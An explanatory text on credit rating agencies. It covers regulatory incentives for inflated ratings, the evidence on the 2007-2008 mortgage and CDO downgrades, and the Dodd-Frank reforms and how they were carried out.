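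Suppose 100 issuers want an AAA rating and 60 deserve it. The rating agency can spend $20 million to find out which ones. An informative AAA rating is worth $1 million to each deserving issuer, because investors will accept a lower yield. Regulations give any AAA-rated security a further benefit, whether or not it deserves the rating. The agency collects all of this value in fees.

| Regulatory benefit per AAA security | Agency's profit if it investigates and rates 60 AAA | Agency's profit if it rates all 100 AAA |
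|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40 million | $0 |
| $0.5 million | $70 million | $50 million |
| $1 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1.5 million | $130 million | $150 million |

If the agency rates everyone AAA, investors learn nothing and pay nothing for the information. But once the regulatory benefit exceeds $1 million, the agency does better this way because it saves the cost of investigating and sells 40 more ratings. Partnoy's regulatory license works the same way.

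Opp and colleagues find that smaller regulatory benefits can make ratings either more or less informative, although they always increase the number of highly rated securities. Ratings can become more informative because a high grade brings in more money, which can make it worthwhile for the agency to look harder for issuers that deserve one. The danger comes when a rule's reward is large compared with the value of the information, so the model does not imply that every rule based on ratings damages them.

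This model explains why a regulated buyer who privately doubts a rating would still want the lower capital charge. It explains less well why banks such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch kept tranches on which they then lost heavily, unless they too cared more about the regulatory treatment than the risk. Some buyers probably trusted the ratings, while others only found them useful. Both groups would have bought the same AAA securities, so one cannot tell from sales figures alone how many investors were deceived.

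### What happened as Fitch grew

Moody's and S&P had long dominated the market for corporate bond ratings when Fitch became a serious third competitor. This allowed economists to test whether competition improves ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's market share to study how the two larger agencies responded.

Becker and Milbourn found that as Fitch's share grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P went up. The ratings also became less closely related to bond yields, which reflect investors' own view of risk, and worse at predicting default. Safer companies could explain the higher ratings, but not why the ratings became less informative.

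Most large corporate bonds had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, so issuers had little chance to hide the less favorable one. The results look more like catering than shopping. One possible reason is that competition reduces the profits an agency can expect from a good reputation, so it has less to lose. Becker and Milbourn offer several explanations and do not settle on one.

The main difficulty with these findings is that Fitch did not gain customers at random. It may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising, or becoming harder to get right, for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does increased competition affect credit ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's market share and found no relationship between it and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. This seriously challenges the claim that competition from Fitch inflated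 corporate ratings, so the original findings are better treated as a warning than as proof.

Competition had a different effect on ratings of insurance companies. A.M. Best was the only agency in that market until S&P entered. Jeon and Lovo cite a study by Doherty and colleagues, who found that S&P applied stricter standards than A.M. Best.

A new agency can succeed by being stricter if some customers want to prove they are better than others with the same grade. A strong insurer that shares an A with weaker ones may pay for a tougher assessment because a good result would set it apart. But this works only if the people who read the ratings care which agency issued them. A broker-dealer got the same haircut on a bond whichever recognized agencies had rated it investment grade, so the haircut rule gave issuers no reason to seek out the strictest agencies.

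## The downgrades of 2007–2008 and the evidence on their causes

On July 10, 2007, Moody's downgraded 399 securities backed by subprime mortgages, and S&P announced that it might downgrade 612. House prices were falling, and homeowners were defaulting much faster than the agencies' models had predicted. Over the following years the agencies downgraded most of the mortgage securities from the end of the boom. Investigators and economists have since tried to work out how much the original ratings were too high because issuers paid for them, and how much because the agencies, like many others, misjudged the housing market.

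### Downgrades, defaults and losses

The agencies' critics usually cite downgrades, while their defenders usually cite realized losses, meaning money that investors will never get back. A downgrade is only a change in an agency's opinion, and even a mortgage security that defaults can lose only a small part of its principal. The agencies downgraded most AAA mortgage securities from the last years of the boom, but many of them eventually repaid nearly everything.

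The downgrade figures below come from the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, except those in the second row, which come from the Senate subcommittee's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

| Securities | Original grade | Later downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| RMBS that Moody's rated in 2006 | Aaa | 83% fell by at least one notch |
| Subprime RMBS from 2006 and 2007 | AAA | More than 90% fell to junk |
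| CDOs that Moody's rated | Aaa | More than 80% fell to junk |
| CDOs that Moody's rated | Baa | More than 90% fell to junk |

*MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) studied securities backed by subprime and Alt-A mortgages. Alt-A borrowers had better credit scores than subprime borrowers but often gave little proof of their income. Ratings on the securities issued before 2005 changed little on balance. Those issued from 2005 onwards fell by an average of 3 to 10 notches, depending on the year of issue, and the 2006 and 2007 securities fell furthest. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) covered structured finance as a whole and found that securities backed by first mortgages or home equity loans accounted for 64% of all downgrades in 2007 and 2008.

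Defaults were very common below the AAA level. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas 2023) follows the bonds in the ABX indices, which track the cost of insuring subprime securities. Each index covered 20 deals from a six-month period, and the four sets of indices contained 400 bonds, spread evenly over the grades AAA, AA, A, BBB and BBB-. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of these bonds would lose at least some principal, and more than 292 eventually did. In July they named 257 bonds that would lose all their principal, and all 257 did. Only 240 of the 400 bonds were originally rated A or lower, so at least 17 of the bonds that lost everything were originally rated AA or AAA.

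Realized losses on AAA RMBS were much smaller. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018) summarizes a working paper that followed private RMBS until 2013. By then the AAA securities had lost an average of 2.3%, and the subprime ones had done particularly well. This is consistent with the many failed bonds because those bonds were small. In the average subprime deal, AAA tranches made up 82% of the money, and everything below them, which absorbed losses first, made up the other 18%. Alt-A deals had only 7% below the AAA tranches, which may be why their investors did worse even though the loans looked safer.

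An investor who had to sell during the crisis could lose far more than 2.3%. In October 2009, the ABX index for AAA bonds from the second half of 2005 stood at 80% of face value, and the indices for the second half of 2006 and the first half of 2007 stood at 34%. These indices originally tracked the AAA bonds that were last to be repaid in each deal, so they exaggerate the damage to AAA securities in general.

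The largest losses were on CDOs built from mortgage securities and similar assets. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that these CDOs accounted for 42% of all write-downs by financial institutions worldwide. By October 2008, Citigroup had written down $34.1 billion on them, AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. A write-down reduces the value of an asset in a firm's accounts, so these totals include losses that the firms expected but had not yet suffered.

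### What the official inquiries found

In July 2008, the SEC's staff reported on their examination of Moody's, S&P and Fitch. They found that analysts sometimes departed from their models' results without recording why, and that the agencies monitored old ratings less thoroughly than they assigned new ones. In one of the more than two million emails available to the staff, an analyst complained that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it."

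That October, S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, thought the statement seemed correct, because the evidence of mishandling consisted mainly of a few embarrassing emails.

Former employees described the pressure in more detail to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and the Senate subcommittee, which both reported in 2011. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) quotes two of them. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed the Moody's team that rated CDOs of mortgage securities, told the commission that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker then hired another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager,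 said that underwriters were more than willing to threaten to drop an agency from a deal to get their way on whatever concerned them. The commission's final report blamed the failure on this pressure, the agencies' pursuit of market share, flawed models and a lack of staff.

The Senate subcommittee focused on what the agencies knew and how slowly they acted on it. S&P had developed a new version of its LEVELS model, based on more loans and more recent default records, but repeatedly delayed adopting it in 2004 and 2005 and never fully did so. Frank Raiter, the former head of its RMBS group, told the subcommittee that the new model would have required much more protection for the riskiest deals of 2005 to 2007, and that lenders might then have found the loans behind those deals unprofitable. The subcommittee also found that when the agencies tightened their models for new securities in 2006,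 they did not retest the securities they had already rated.

In September 2005, S&P published an article about the "red-hot" housing market titled "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?", and internal emails at both Moody's and S&P show that senior managers knew mortgages were getting worse. This evidence weakens the claim that nobody at the agencies could have imagined a housing slump. But managers could have expected more subprime borrowers to default without expecting the losses to reach AAA investors.

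These inquiries establish that analysts were under pressure and that managers neglected the models, but not how many ratings would otherwise have been different. The witnesses spoke after the collapse, some about former employers, and the investigators chose the most striking emails. To measure the effect on ratings, economists had to compare large numbers of securities.

### RMBS standards over the boom

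In September 2007 Michael Kanef, a Moody's executive, told the Senate that the agency had responded to the growing risk by raising its loss expectations and the protection it required on subprime pools by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. Whether this was enough depends on how much riskier the loans had become.

Ashcraft and colleagues measured this with data on 12.1 million loans in 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals, nearly 90% of those issued from 2001 to 2007. They built a simple statistical model to predict each loan's chance of being in serious default after a year. Its inputs included the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the documentation and recent local house prices, all of which the agencies also used. To avoid hindsight, they re-estimated the model for every six-month group of deals, using only data from at least three months before. They then compared each deal's predicted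 default rate with the protection below its AAA tranche, allowing for bond insurance, surplus interest and how widely the loans were spread across the country.

From 2001 to 2004, the agencies became stricter. Between early 2005 and mid-2007, protection stayed roughly constant while the loans became riskier. Relative to that risk, protection fell by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals. So in a $1 billion subprime deal, about $130 million of the securities rated AAA in mid-2007 would have had a lower rating by the standards of early 2005.

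About half of the decline came from slowing house prices, which made the model predict more defaults. An agency that deliberately ignores swings in the housing market might not have reacted to the slowdown. But the other half remained when Ashcraft and colleagues held house price growth fixed, and it came mainly from worse loans, such as those that were larger relative to the value of the house.

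They also tested whether the agencies had ranked deals from the same period correctly. If ratings reflect everything known about the loans, two deals with the same protection should perform about equally well. But when a simple model predicted a 10% higher default rate for one of two such deals (5.5% instead of 5%, for example), that deal had 8% to 15% more early defaults. Deals with many poorly documented loans did worse still, even compared with deals that were risky in other ways. Both patterns appeared in every year from 2001 to 2007, so the housing crash did not create them.

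The simple model was also almost always better than the agencies' protection levels at predicting early defaults. This comparison is slightly unfair to the agencies, because the model was built to predict only first-year defaults, while a rating covers the whole life of a security. It is still a poor result for firms that had more data and could judge the quality of the lender. The ratings did have some value, since deals with worse loans tended to have more protection, as they should.

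Standards declined as new deals peaked, which fits the theory of Bolton and colleagues that agencies relax their standards when there is a lot of business to win. The poor results for badly documented loans fit Skreta and Veldkamp's prediction that ratings are most inflated where quality is hardest to judge. But the agencies also charged issuers between 2001 and 2004, when they were becoming stricter. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that the agencies may have been slow to learn. High early defaults on loans from 2001 and 2002 could have made analysts cautious, and low early defaults on loans from 2003 to 2005 could have made them complacent.

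### CDO ratings above the model's result

The departures from models that the SEC's staff had noticed were large for CDOs. Griffin and Tang analyzed 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using records from one large agency, which their later work with Nickerson identifies as S&P. For each CDO, they compared the share that the agency rated AAA with the AAA share that its model would support. The actual share was larger in 84% of cases, and the difference averaged 12.1% of the CDO's value. The agency added more when its model supported a smaller AAA share.

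| Group of CDOs | AAA share in the model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the smallest AAA share in the model | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Fifth with the largest AAA share in the model | About 85% | Almost none | 85.3% |

A $1 billion CDO in the first group therefore had about $268 million more AAA securities than the model supported. The adjustments made very different CDOs look alike, which would suit bankers who wanted a large AAA tranche regardless of what was in the pool.

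Griffin and Tang found that features that could justify departing from a model, such as an experienced manager or an insurer's guarantee on part of the deal, did not explain the analysts' adjustments. The CDOs with the largest adjustments also had more downgrades later, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the analysts had been adding useful information.

The agency had also departed from its own default standard. According to the published version of the study, Griffin and Tang (2012), 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the agency's standard for AA. This departure added about 2.7% of a CDO's value to the AAA tranches, much less than the adjustments did. With both departures included, the average AAA tranche had only as much protection as the agency's rules required for BBB. The 2009 draft estimated that the AAA tranches of the 916 CDOs were together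 worth $86 billion less than if they had deserved that rating.

These calculations treat the agency's model as the correct standard, but as the previous sections explained, the models underestimated how likely mortgage securities were to fail together. S&P could have followed its model exactly and still given AAA ratings to many CDOs that later collapsed.

### Shopping, catering and the rival's opinion

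Griffin, Nickerson and Tang looked for the reason for the adjustments by comparing the detailed assumptions that S&P and Moody's had made for 716 CDOs. The two agencies' estimates of the default probability of the same pool differed by an average of 30.3%, and their correlation assumptions by 57.2%. When they ran both sets of assumptions through a single model, the resulting AAA tranches differed in size by 10.5%. Yet the agencies almost always published the same AAA rating for the same tranche.

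They could do this because the stricter agency adjusted its result towards the more lenient agency's. When Moody's assumptions allowed a 10% larger AAA tranche than S&P's, S&P added about 7% to its own model's result. When S&P was more lenient, Moody's added about 3.5%. The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but a banker who dealt with both could tell one what the other had said.

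Larger adjustments predicted larger downgrades. S&P would have been right to adjust its ratings if Moody's had noticed something that S&P's model left out, but such adjustments should have made the ratings more accurate. The agency that had originally considered a pool riskier also later downgraded the CDO further than its rival did, so its first judgment had apparently been sound. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the agencies were catering to issuers, although they acknowledge that their regressions simplify how the two agencies influenced each other.

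Pure shopping explains much less, at least for AAA tranches. If issuers were hiding unfavorable opinions, securities with only one rating should have done worse than those with two. In a larger sample of 2,790 CDOs, however, AAA tranches rated by only one of Moody's and S&P performed better than those rated by both. Investors had evidently expected the opposite, because they demanded higher yields on the tranches with one rating. These tranches were also uncommon, since 84.7% by value of the AAA tranches rated by either agency were rated by both.

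The evidence for ratings shopping is stronger for lower-rated tranches. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied a wider range of structured securities and found that agencies more often downgraded tranches that had only one rating. Ashcraft and colleagues found something similar for subprime deals, and Mandel cites a study of mortgage securities in which realized losses below the AAA level were much higher on tranches with one rating. However, Benmelech and Dlugosz doubted that shopping had caused the collapse, because most of the tranches in their sample had two or three ratings. In more than 99% of Ashcraft and colleagues' deals, at least two agencies had rated the senior tranches.

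None of these tests can detect an issuer that consulted three agencies and published only two of their opinions, or one that avoided a strict agency from the start. The figures therefore limit how much the most visible kind of ratings shopping could have mattered, but not how much less visible kinds could have.

### Did large issuers get better ratings?

If agencies wanted to protect their income, they should have been most generous to the issuers that brought them the most business. He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, tested this with private mortgage securities issued between 2000 and 2006. In 2000, large and small issuers had almost the same share of each deal rated AAA. By 2006, the share was about 10 percentage points higher for large issuers. Part of this gap reflects other differences between the deals. After controlling for the observable ones, He and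 colleagues estimated that an issuer with a tenth of the market got an AAA share only 1.5 to 2 percentage points larger than a very small issuer.

The AAA share is an imperfect test, because a favored issuer might use its influence to include worse loans in the pool instead of asking for a larger AAA tranche. He and colleagues therefore also examined yields and prices. During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded about 0.15 percentage points more yield on securities from large issuers than on others with the same rating. They demanded no significant difference in quieter years. By April 2009, the prices of large issuers' boom-year securities had fallen by about 10 percentage points more than those of similar securities from small issuers.

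Some investors, then, did not take AAA at face value. But the extra yield was small compared with what they stood to lose. The average tranche lasted 5.6 years, so 0.15% a year adds up to about 0.84%. That is fair payment for the risk of a further 10% fall in price only if such a crash has about a one in twelve chance of happening. (April 2009 was close to the worst moment to sell, so an investor who could wait may have needed less.)

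The results could also have arisen without favoritism if large issuers bought worse loans and hid the faults from both the agencies and investors. The six largest issuers of 2006, including Countrywide, Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual, all failed in the crisis, so they were not typical firms. When He and colleagues compared each issuer only with itself over time, the difference in yields remained, but the differences in AAA share and in later AAA prices were no longer statistically significant.

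### The case for an honest mistake

The agencies attribute the downgrades to their mistaken forecasts of house prices. In 2009 Sharma wrote that S&P had assumed some decline, based on records going back to the Great Depression, but that prices fell far more steeply than S&P or virtually anyone else in the market had expected.

Considerable evidence supports this. Ashcraft and colleagues cite Gerardi and others (2008), who found that models using only pre-crisis information could explain the rise in defaults reasonably well once the researchers entered the actual path of house prices. The models could therefore estimate fairly well how falling prices would affect borrowers, but the forecasts had not included the fall itself. Large banks made the same mistake when investing their own money.

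The ratings also kept some value as rankings. Mandel compared Moody's and S&P's ratings from 2006 with defaults over the next ten years and found that higher-rated RMBS and CDOs defaulted less often. This test is easy to pass, because the tranches of any deal lose money in a fixed order, but it shows that the grades were not random.

The strongest evidence in the agencies' defense is that AAA RMBS lost only 2.3% on average, but that is still too much for a typical AAA security. Moody's allowed an Aaa security an expected loss of no more than 0.0016% over five years. A security that loses 2.3% in a housing crash and nothing otherwise meets that limit only if the chance of a crash is less than about one in 1,400. If the chance is one in 20, the expected loss is 0.115%, which is about 70 times the Aaa limit but well below the 0.605% that Moody's allowed for Baa1. On this rough calculation (which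 ignores that some of the losses came after the first five years), the average AAA RMBS deserved a grade a few notches lower, but not junk, so some of the later downgrades probably went too far.

The defense works less well for the lower grades. In February 2007, JP Morgan analysts looked at 40 subprime bonds from 2006 rated BBB-. They expected 20 to default even if house prices stayed level that year, and 36 if prices fell by 3%. These investment-grade bonds were in danger even without an unprecedented crash, and CDOs were full of bonds like them.

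Others also forecast the decline, including the chief economist at UBS, who predicted in December 2006 that house prices would fall by 15%. By April 2008 they had. One correct forecast doesn't prove that the agencies should have agreed with it, since somebody predicts a crash in most years. But an AAA rating is supposed to hold up even in conditions the agency considers unlikely, so the agencies had to consider more than the forecast they thought most probable.

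### Ratings after the fees had gone

The collapse of the market was an accidental test of how much the fees mattered. Sales of new subprime securities fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $351 million in 2008, leaving S&P with no such business to win. If the hope of fees had been the only thing keeping its ratings too high, S&P should have corrected them quickly. Lucas compared its ratings with UBS's forecasts from 2008, some of which he had made himself.

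| | April 2008 | July 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| What UBS predicted | Some loss of principal | Complete loss of principal |
| Number of bonds | 292 | 257 |
| Still investment grade at S&P | 96 | 39 |
| Rated CC, which Lucas considers the only suitable grade | 29 | 36 |

In April 2008, S&P still rated 24 of the 292 bonds AAA. Investors had been far more pessimistic for months. At the end of 2007, they were paying 71% to 81% of face value upfront to insure BBB- bonds in the ABX indices, which roughly means they expected losses at least that large. S&P was even slower with CDOs. UBS predicted in August 2007 that the top tranche of ACA ABS CDO 2006-2 would suffer severe losses, and S&P took another 11 months to give it a rating that indicated distress.

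Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better, but he does not think this absolves the issuer-pays model. In his view, S&P's skills had declined because it had earned good money for decades without having to judge credit well, since both issuers and regulated investors wanted high ratings. If he is right, ending issuer-pays would remove a reason to inflate ratings but would not make the analysts more skilled.

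The test is imperfect. S&P still rated other securities for many of the same banks, and a rapid series of downgrades would have amounted to admitting that its original ratings were wrong, just as investors were looking for someone to blame. Agencies also try not to change ratings too often. Lucas also chose forecasts that proved correct, so the test compares S&P with some of the best predictions of the time. Even so, it is hard to see why an agency with capable analysts would keep an investment-grade rating in July 2008 on bonds that were about to lose everything.

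### How much each explanation accounts for

The error about house prices probably accounts for most of the downgrades of AAA RMBS. It explains why all the agencies failed at the same time and why securities issued just before the crash did worst. But it doesn't explain the whole decline in standards from 2005, because about half of the 13-point fall in protection for subprime deals remains after allowing for house prices. That half could have come from the agencies' wish to keep issuers happy, from outdated models, or from both.

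The agencies' own decisions mattered more for CDOs. In Griffin and Tang's sample, an average of 12% of each CDO was rated AAA without support from the model. Where S&P's assumptions were stricter than Moody's by a typical amount, matching Moody's would have led S&P to add about 7%. The two studies use different samples and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that competition between the agencies could explain a large part of the adjustments. The CDOs would still have done very badly without the adjustments, because the RMBS ratings used in the models were too high and the correlations too low. Favoritism towards large issuers seems to have had a smaller effect, and issuers' choice of a single lenient agency hardly mattered for AAA tranches.

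Researchers can't tell from the data why an analyst accepted an optimistic assumption. An analyst who wants a deal to go ahead may find reasons to believe that house prices will keep rising, and the resulting rating looks like an honest mistake. Incompetence is just as hard to separate from incentives. S&P's outdated mortgage model was a technical failing, but according to Raiter, the company's managers saw no profit in replacing it.

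Economists also lack a comparison group. For corporate bonds in the 1970s, Jiang and colleagues could compare an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. But all the major agencies charged issuers for rating mortgage securities, and there was only one nationwide crash, so nobody can observe how an agency paid by investors would have rated the same deals.

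## The Dodd-Frank reforms and how they were carried out, 2010–2017

Congress changed the law on credit ratings before either of the main official inquiries had reported. The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act became law on July 21, 2010, and its sections 931 to 939H dealt with the rating agencies.

Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, divides the agencies' critics into two camps. One blamed conflicts of interest, and wanted either to make the agencies easier to sue or to stop issuers from choosing them. The other agreed with Partnoy that the problem came from rules that rewarded high ratings, and wanted to repeal those rules. The Act did some of both, though the two approaches didn't fit together very well, since one aimed to improve ratings and the other to make people rely on them less.

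### Removing ratings from federal rules

Section 939A was meant to end the regulatory license, Partnoy's term for the value that rules give to a rating. Every federal regulator had one year to review its regulations, remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings", and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate. Section 939 directly deleted references to ratings from several statutes, effective July 2012.

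Deciding what to use instead of ratings was harder. Most regulators let each firm judge the bonds it held, but kept the power to inspect how it did so.

| Rule, and year of the change | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds that banks may buy (2012) | Investment-grade rating | The bank finds that the issuer has adequate capacity to pay |
| Brokers' net capital (2013) | Two investment-grade ratings | The firm finds that the bond has minimal credit risk |
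| Money market funds (2015) | At least 97% of assets in the top short-term grade | The fund's board finds that each security has minimal credit risk |
| Regulation M, against manipulating prices during an offering (2023) | One investment-grade rating | For corporate bonds, a default probability calculated with a model |

Partnoy considers the bank rules the best example of successful reform. Banks may still consult ratings, but they must also document other evidence and examine large or complicated holdings more closely. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, suggests market measures of risk as one source of this evidence.

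The new capital rule for brokers shows the drawback of this approach. In the earlier example, a broker-dealer with $100 million of corporate bonds needed $8 million less capital if two recognized agencies rated the bonds investment grade. The new rule gives it the same reduction if it decides, under its own written procedures, that the bonds carry minimal credit risk. The SEC's examiners can check the procedures, but the firm making the judgment profits directly from a favorable answer. Coffee foresaw this problem, arguing that money market funds and similar institutions are under pressure to take too much risk because they compete for customers by offering high returns. Something therefore has to replace ratings as the limit on risk.

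The work took far longer than a year. The SEC needed two proposals and a final rule to change the test for money market funds. In the *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*, an SEC commissioner said the June 2023 change completed this part of the mandate, almost 12 years after the deadline.

Even then, many references to ratings survived. Section 939A covered regulations, so it did not affect statutes such as the highway finance law, which still makes some federal loans depend on investment-grade ratings from two agencies. It also did not apply to state laws or the international standards for bank capital. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a new rule that included a rating cutoff at BBB-.

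Many investors also kept using ratings voluntarily. Partnoy found minimum ratings in the investment policies of West Virginia, Los Angeles County and the University of Miami. In November 2015 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, adopted a policy that authorized only Moody's, S&P and Fitch as outside rating agencies. At the time, CalPERS was suing Moody's over ratings from before the crisis.

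Partnoy attributes this to "stickiness," meaning that after four decades of rules based on ratings, investors find it difficult and expensive to stop using them. Mollengarden (2018), in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*, thinks that section 939A was a mistake from the start. Congress believed that investors relied on ratings too much, which implies that some reliance is fine, but it told regulators to remove every reference to ratings. He compares this to fighting obesity by requiring everyone to stop eating. Many investors used ratings because they could not analyze complicated securities themselves, and removing the references did not change that. Mollengarden prefers the European Union's more gradual approach.

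CalPERS's policy fits both explanations. CalPERS was a large investor with its own analysts, so habit probably mattered, but it also had to give its managers some simple limit on risk, and ratings were the obvious choice.

### New rules for the agencies

The Act required the SEC to write most of its new rules for the agencies within a year. The SEC adopted the main set in August 2014, three years late.

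Some of the SEC's 2014 rules dealt with conflicts of interest. Earlier rules prohibited an analyst who worked on a rating from negotiating its fee, and an agency from rating a security it had helped design. The 2014 rules also barred anyone in sales or marketing from taking part in deciding ratings or developing methods. If an analyst left to work for an issuer or underwriter whose securities he or she had rated, the agency had to check whether the prospect of the job had influenced those ratings.

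Other rules dealt with controls and disclosure. Each agency had to send the SEC an annual report on its internal controls, with a statement signed by its chief executive. It had to publish default rates and rating changes over one, three and ten years in a standard format, so that investors could compare agencies. Each new rating had to come with a form explaining its main assumptions and the limits of its data. If an outside firm had checked the loans in a pool, the agency had to publish that firm's certificate. This last rule addressed the unchecked loan data of the boom, but it did not require anyone to check the loans.

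The table lists some of the Act's lesser provisions.

| Section | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 935 | Agencies must consider credible information about an issuer from other sources | It applied without further rules |
| 936 | Analysts must meet standards of training and pass tests | The 2014 rules let each agency set its own standards |
| 938 | Agencies must define each rating symbol and use it consistently | The 2014 rules required this, but agencies may use separate symbols for different kinds of security |
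| 939(h) | The SEC must study whether all agencies should use the same terms | Its staff recommended no further action in 2012 |

The Act left in place the 2006 ban on regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. In 2010 the European Commission proposed going somewhat further, with a plan that, according to Coffee, would have let the European supervisor evaluate the agencies' methods.

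### Examinations without names

Section 932 created the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, which opened in June 2012. Its staff must examine every NRSRO at least once a year and publish a summary of their findings.

Partnoy reviewed the summary for 2015 and found problems much like those from before the crisis. Senior staff at one of the larger agencies had changed rating committees' decisions, contrary to the agency's own policies. Another agency had departed from its model's results for several ratings without properly recording why. Two had files with inaccurate information or missing documents, including the inputs to models for structured securities. One had issued an unsolicited rating to win market share.

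The summary does not name the agencies, describing them only as "larger" or "smaller". There are three larger ones, so a reader who learns that two of them kept poor records can work out that at least one was Moody's or S&P, but not which. Partnoy requested the names under the Freedom of Information Act, and the SEC refused. He argues that withholding them protects the agencies from the reputational damage that is supposed to keep them honest.

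Keeping the agencies' names secret can be defended. Bank supervisors also keep their examination results confidential, partly so that banks will be open about their problems, and an examiner's finding is not a proven violation. The Act requires a summary of the "essential findings" in an easily understandable format. Partnoy reasonably infers from this that Congress wanted names, but the passage he quotes does not mention them. Still, investors who use ratings have to decide which agency to believe, while a depositor with an insured account can safely ignore how well the bank keeps its records.

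The office also cannot punish anyone itself. Partnoy had proposed an independent board with its own disciplinary powers, like the one that oversees auditors. Senator Christopher Dodd mentioned the idea at a hearing in 2009, but Congress did not adopt it. Other SEC officials can bring cases, and these do name the agency. In January 2015, S&P settled with the SEC over ratings it had issued in 2011. It agreed to pay more than $58 million and to stop rating one type of commercial mortgage security for a year. Partnoy knew of no discipline for the failings described in the 2015 summary.

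### Liability and the Ford Credit letters

When a company sells securities to the public, it files a registration statement with the SEC. If the statement contains a serious error, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue the accountants, engineers and other experts whose work was used in it. Investors don't have to prove that an expert was careless, but the expert can defend itself by proving that it investigated properly and had good reason to believe what it said. An expert can be sued under this section only if it consented in writing to the use of its work.

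From 1982, the SEC's Rule 436(g) exempted NRSROs from this liability. Agencies without SEC recognition were not exempt, so recognition reduced an agency's legal risk as well as bringing it more business. The SEC's *Concept Release on Possible Rescission of Rule 436(g)* (2009) asked whether the difference was still justified.

The SEC published eleven responses, which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011) summarizes. Five came from employees and consultants of the rating agencies, and all five opposed repeal. Two lawyers writing for Moody's warned that agencies might be unable to issue ratings at all if they had to prove in court that they had not been negligent. Four responses supported repeal, including those from CalPERS and the mutual fund industry's trade body.

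Congress provided in section 939G that Rule 436(g) "shall have no force or effect". The section took effect on July 22, 2010, the day after the Act became law.

The agencies responded by refusing to consent. They would still rate securities, but issuers could not quote the ratings in a registration statement. This hardly affected ordinary corporate bonds, which had different disclosure rules. But an SEC rule called Regulation AB required the seller of an asset-backed security to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, and most sales depended on one. Without the agency's consent, the seller could not legally include the rating or omit it.

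The public market for new asset-backed securities stopped. Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, had reportedly pulled a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans, according to *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* in the trade publication Asset Securitization Report. On July 22 the SEC's staff sent Ford a no-action letter, the device they had once used to recognize rating agencies. In it, they said that for six months they would not recommend enforcement against any issuer of asset-backed securities that left out the ratings. Ford then went ahead with its sale.

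That November, SEC staff extended the relief "pending further notice" in a second letter, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010). They explained that the agencies still refused to consent, so without the extension nobody could sell registered asset-backed securities. They also noted that registration itself protects investors.

The letters left the old exemption repealed but suspended the disclosure rule that would have given the repeal practical effect. The agencies avoided liability under section 11 because the registration statement did not include their ratings, though investors could still find them elsewhere.

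The Massachusetts Attorney General, Martha Coakley, told the SEC in March 2011 that it had defeated the clear intent of Congress. Her letter lists three other things it could have done:

- wait for the market to find a price for the agencies' new liability
- recognize new agencies that were willing to consent
- create an exemption through a formal rule, which would have carried some legal risk.

Whether the first option would have worked depends on how strongly an agency's mistakes are correlated. Suppose an agency charges $500,000 to rate a $1 billion deal and thinks it has a 1% chance of having to pay investors $50 million. Its expected cost is $500,000, which it could cover by doubling its fee. The arranger would then pay an extra 0.05% of the deal, which seems affordable.

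But Coffee points out that a single flaw in a rating model can affect hundreds of securities. If the agency rates 200 such deals in a year and the same flaw affects them all, it owes $10 billion, while the higher fees brought in only $100 million. An auditor's mistake, by contrast, usually affects only one client. Coffee therefore wanted stronger liability with a cap on the total. In his view, the agencies could never compensate investors for losses on this scale, so liability should make them more careful without bankrupting them.

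Section 939G did not cap agencies' liability. It also seemed inconsistent with section 933, which made it somewhat easier to sue an agency for fraud. In drafting section 933, Congress had rejected a House proposal to make agencies liable for gross negligence. Coffee, who drafted the first version of the Senate's alternative, explains that it was meant to encourage agencies to verify the facts behind their ratings. Section 933 requires an investor to show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to verify those facts, whereas section 11 would have required the agency to prove that it had been careful.

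Still, Congress knew that repealing the exemption would increase liability. A congressman had proposed deleting the provision for that reason, and the amendment failed. The agencies' refusal had disrupted the market for only a day or two when the SEC's staff gave way, so nobody found out whether one of them would eventually have consented for a higher fee. *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (Cross, 2010), the announcement by the SEC official in charge, acknowledged that few issuers were using this market at the time, so a longer standoff might have done less harm than in a normal year.

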